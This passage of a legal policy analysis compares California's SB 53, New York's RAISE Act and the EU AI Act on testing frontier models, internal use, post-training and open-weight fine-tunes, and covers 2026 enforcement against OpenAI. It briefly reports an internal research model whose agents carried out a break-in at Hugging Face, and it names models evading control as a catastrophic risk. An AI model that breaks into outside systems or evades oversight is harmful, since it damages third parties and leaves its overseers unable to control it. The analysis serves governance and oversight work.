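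California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's will take effect on January 1, 2027. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contain the same main definitions. Both define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes pretraining and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer.

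Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. This exception covers outside testers, and probably the contractors who rated Anthropic's models while the biological filters were off.

Neither law defines "substantially modified". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a model has been substantially modified. The frameworks must also cover how developers set and test for capability thresholds, use outside assessors, and manage risks from internal use.

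When one of these companies deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. Both laws define catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

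The summary doesn't have to name the checkpoint or state whether refusals were on. A company could test only the released system and still comply, if its own framework allowed this. It would take a greater legal risk by presenting the system's refusals as proof that the model lacked the knowledge. Both laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though they exempt reasonable statements made in good faith.

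The two laws differ more in how the states enforce them:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Summaries of internal risk assessments | Every 3 months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every 3 months, or on another reasonable schedule the state agrees to |
| Registration | Not required | Required for large developers |
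| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Power to add reporting rules | Very limited | Broad |

### A model used only inside the company

The EU AI Act's introductory text exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. An internal model that helps researchers run experiments might qualify, but it is less clear whether one that writes most of the code for a commercial product would.

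The exemption may also not apply if the internal model shares a pretraining run with a released one. According to Orrick, the Commission treats the two as the same model, so the code's lifecycle testing should extend to the internal version. One of the models in OpenAI's July incidents came from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI later released, but had different post-training. If the two shared a pretraining run, there is a good argument that the code covered both. Under the guidance, this argument is weaker for an internal model with its own pretraining run.

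In California and New York, the company doesn't have to publish a report, because it hasn't deployed the model. If the model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, a large developer's framework must still cover risks from internal use, including the risk that the model gets around oversight. The company must also review its assessments before deciding to use the model "extensively" internally, a term neither law defines. OpenAI could have argued that the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was not in extensive use because only a few staff used it, even though hundreds of its agents ran at once.

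Every three months, the developer sends the state a confidential summary of "any assessment" of the risk from internal use, so the state may learn of a change late. Neither law sets a minimum number of tests, so the duty to test depends on the company's own framework.

New York also requires a large developer to file a statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). Internal work in New York would therefore trigger the filing. The statement has to identify the company, its owners and its contacts, but it doesn't have to identify the company's models or report their test results.

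On a literal reading, a snapshot may not count as a frontier model. If a company plans to use 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and has finished 80% of the training, it has used 9.6 × 10²⁵, just under the limit. The company is already a frontier developer, because that definition includes computation it intends to use.

### A released model with two more months of reinforcement learning

The EU rules give the clearest answer when a developer does further post-training on a model it has already assessed. It is legally still the same model, but the old assessment may no longer be good enough. If the post-training materially changes the model's capabilities, the code requires an updated report to the EU's AI Office, which OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework already reflects. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a new full assessment before offering the changed version to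 customers.

The developer still has to judge what is material. Lighter tests at the trigger points should help, if the developer schedules at least one of them during the two months. A developer that sets trigger points only by the amount of computation used might miss a large gain, such as the 15 points the model in the earlier invented example gained late in post-training.

Under the two states' laws, the extra training can turn an ordinary model into a frontier model. If the model had taken 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations at release and the two months add 1 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁶, and the company must publish a report when it deploys the new version. If the original was already above the limit, a new report is due only if the new version is "substantially modified", and the company defines that term. It could require a 25% increase in computation, in which case the new version in the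 example would not need a report despite its 15-point gain.

A definition based on measured capability would work better. For instance, the framework could require a new report if any dangerous-capability score has risen by more than five points since the last full assessment. Both laws allow a developer to adopt this rule, but neither requires it.

### An open model fine-tuned by a stranger

In the EU, someone who downloads an open model, trains it on hacking and publishes the result is unlikely to have any duties as the model's provider unless the training passes the one-third limit. Even then, Orrick notes, the duties cover only the modification. In practice, the new provider would have to test the whole model to learn what the modification had done, because new training can combine with the model's existing knowledge.

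The original developer therefore has to do most of the testing, and do it before release. The code's rule on matching realistic attackers supports a worst-case study like OpenAI's for gpt-oss. If someone else later makes a much more dangerous version than the study predicted, the developer may have to update its assessment, but it can't recall the weights.

California and New York both count publishing a model's weights as deployment, because their laws define deployment to include making a model available for modification and copying. A large developer must publish its risk assessment by the time it releases the weights. Fine-tuning by outsiders is foreseeable, so a serious assessment should account for it, but neither law requires testers to fine-tune the model themselves.

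A developer can disregard the risk from information that is already public in a similar form, but only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model, the laws' term for a general-purpose AI model. The developer can point to a textbook, for example, but not to a rival's open model that gives the same answer. This limits the argument, used by both OpenAI and Meta, that releasing an open model adds little to what existing open models can do.

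The stranger probably has no duties as a frontier developer, because that definition depends on the computation a person has used or intends to use, and the stranger has used very little. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York also excludes companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models. Fine-tuning changes the model, so this exclusion doesn't clearly cover it. The modified copy could still be a frontier model, because its total computation includes the original training.

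If the copy causes a disaster, the original developer has to decide whether to report it. Both laws require a developer to report incidents involving "its frontier models", but leave unclear whether that includes a version modified by someone else. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul's memo on signing the original New York bill would have let a developer describe the limits of its knowledge about a model that an unaffiliated third party had modified. The amended law has no such provision, though it lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

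### Enforcement in 2026

The first public dispute over SB 53 and model testing concerns OpenAI's own promises. In September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times. OpenAI had promised in its Frontier Governance Framework to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. It then released preview and final versions of GPT-5.6, and later GPT-6 Astra, without publishing any tiers.

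OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older *Preparedness Framework*. That is a reasonable defense for cyber risk, since OpenAI had rated Astra Critical. It is weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older framework doesn't assess. OpenAI could also argue that it had promised to assign the tiers but not to publish them, though the law requires a public summary of the results.

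California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has so far used laws other than SB 53. His *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that he had served a subpoena on OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face incident and was monitoring the industry's compliance with state law. He sued on November 16. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53, so the case may not settle what SB 53 requires.

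The complaint alleges that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" safeguards while experimenting with and training its models. It also alleges that the company knew certain models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. A ruling against removing safeguards in itself would discourage the kind of testing that the EU code supports. An order to improve containment and monitoring would address the danger without making the tests less informative. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

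New York is still preparing to enforce its law. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported that registration opened in November and that an Illinois law, SB 315, will also start in 2027. A week later, New York's attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement team, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). In the EU, the Commission's powers to request information, access models and order recalls were due to begin on August 2, 2026.

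### Precise rules or developers' judgment

California and New York penalize large developers for breaking their own frameworks, which makes precise promises riskier than vague ones. It is much easier to show that a company broke a promise to test a helpful-only version within 30 days of release than a promise to do "appropriate testing". Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune that for developers under SB 53, it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". Johnston could make the case against OpenAI only because the company had been specific about its tiers.

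The best argument for this approach is that fixed tests go out of date, which is also the argument companies make for flexible frameworks. The EU code addresses this problem differently, by requiring methods that are at least state of the art unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. This standard can rise as testing improves, and a developer can't lower it by rewriting its framework. But experts may disagree about what the state of the art is, and the code's drafters urged the AI Office to keep issuing guidance.

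Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported in August that OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen the law, which the company had originally opposed. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions of frontier models and developers by January 1, 2027. The law doesn't define a substantially modified model, and it doesn't require the department to review that omission.

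New York can act without a new law because the amended RAISE Act gives rulemaking authority to a new state office (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The office may consider additional reporting requirements if they would improve safety and transparency. It could, for example, require the kind of short statement of the tested version suggested earlier and still let developers choose the tests. Its main limitation may be a lack of staff, as it reportedly got its first full-time employee only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).
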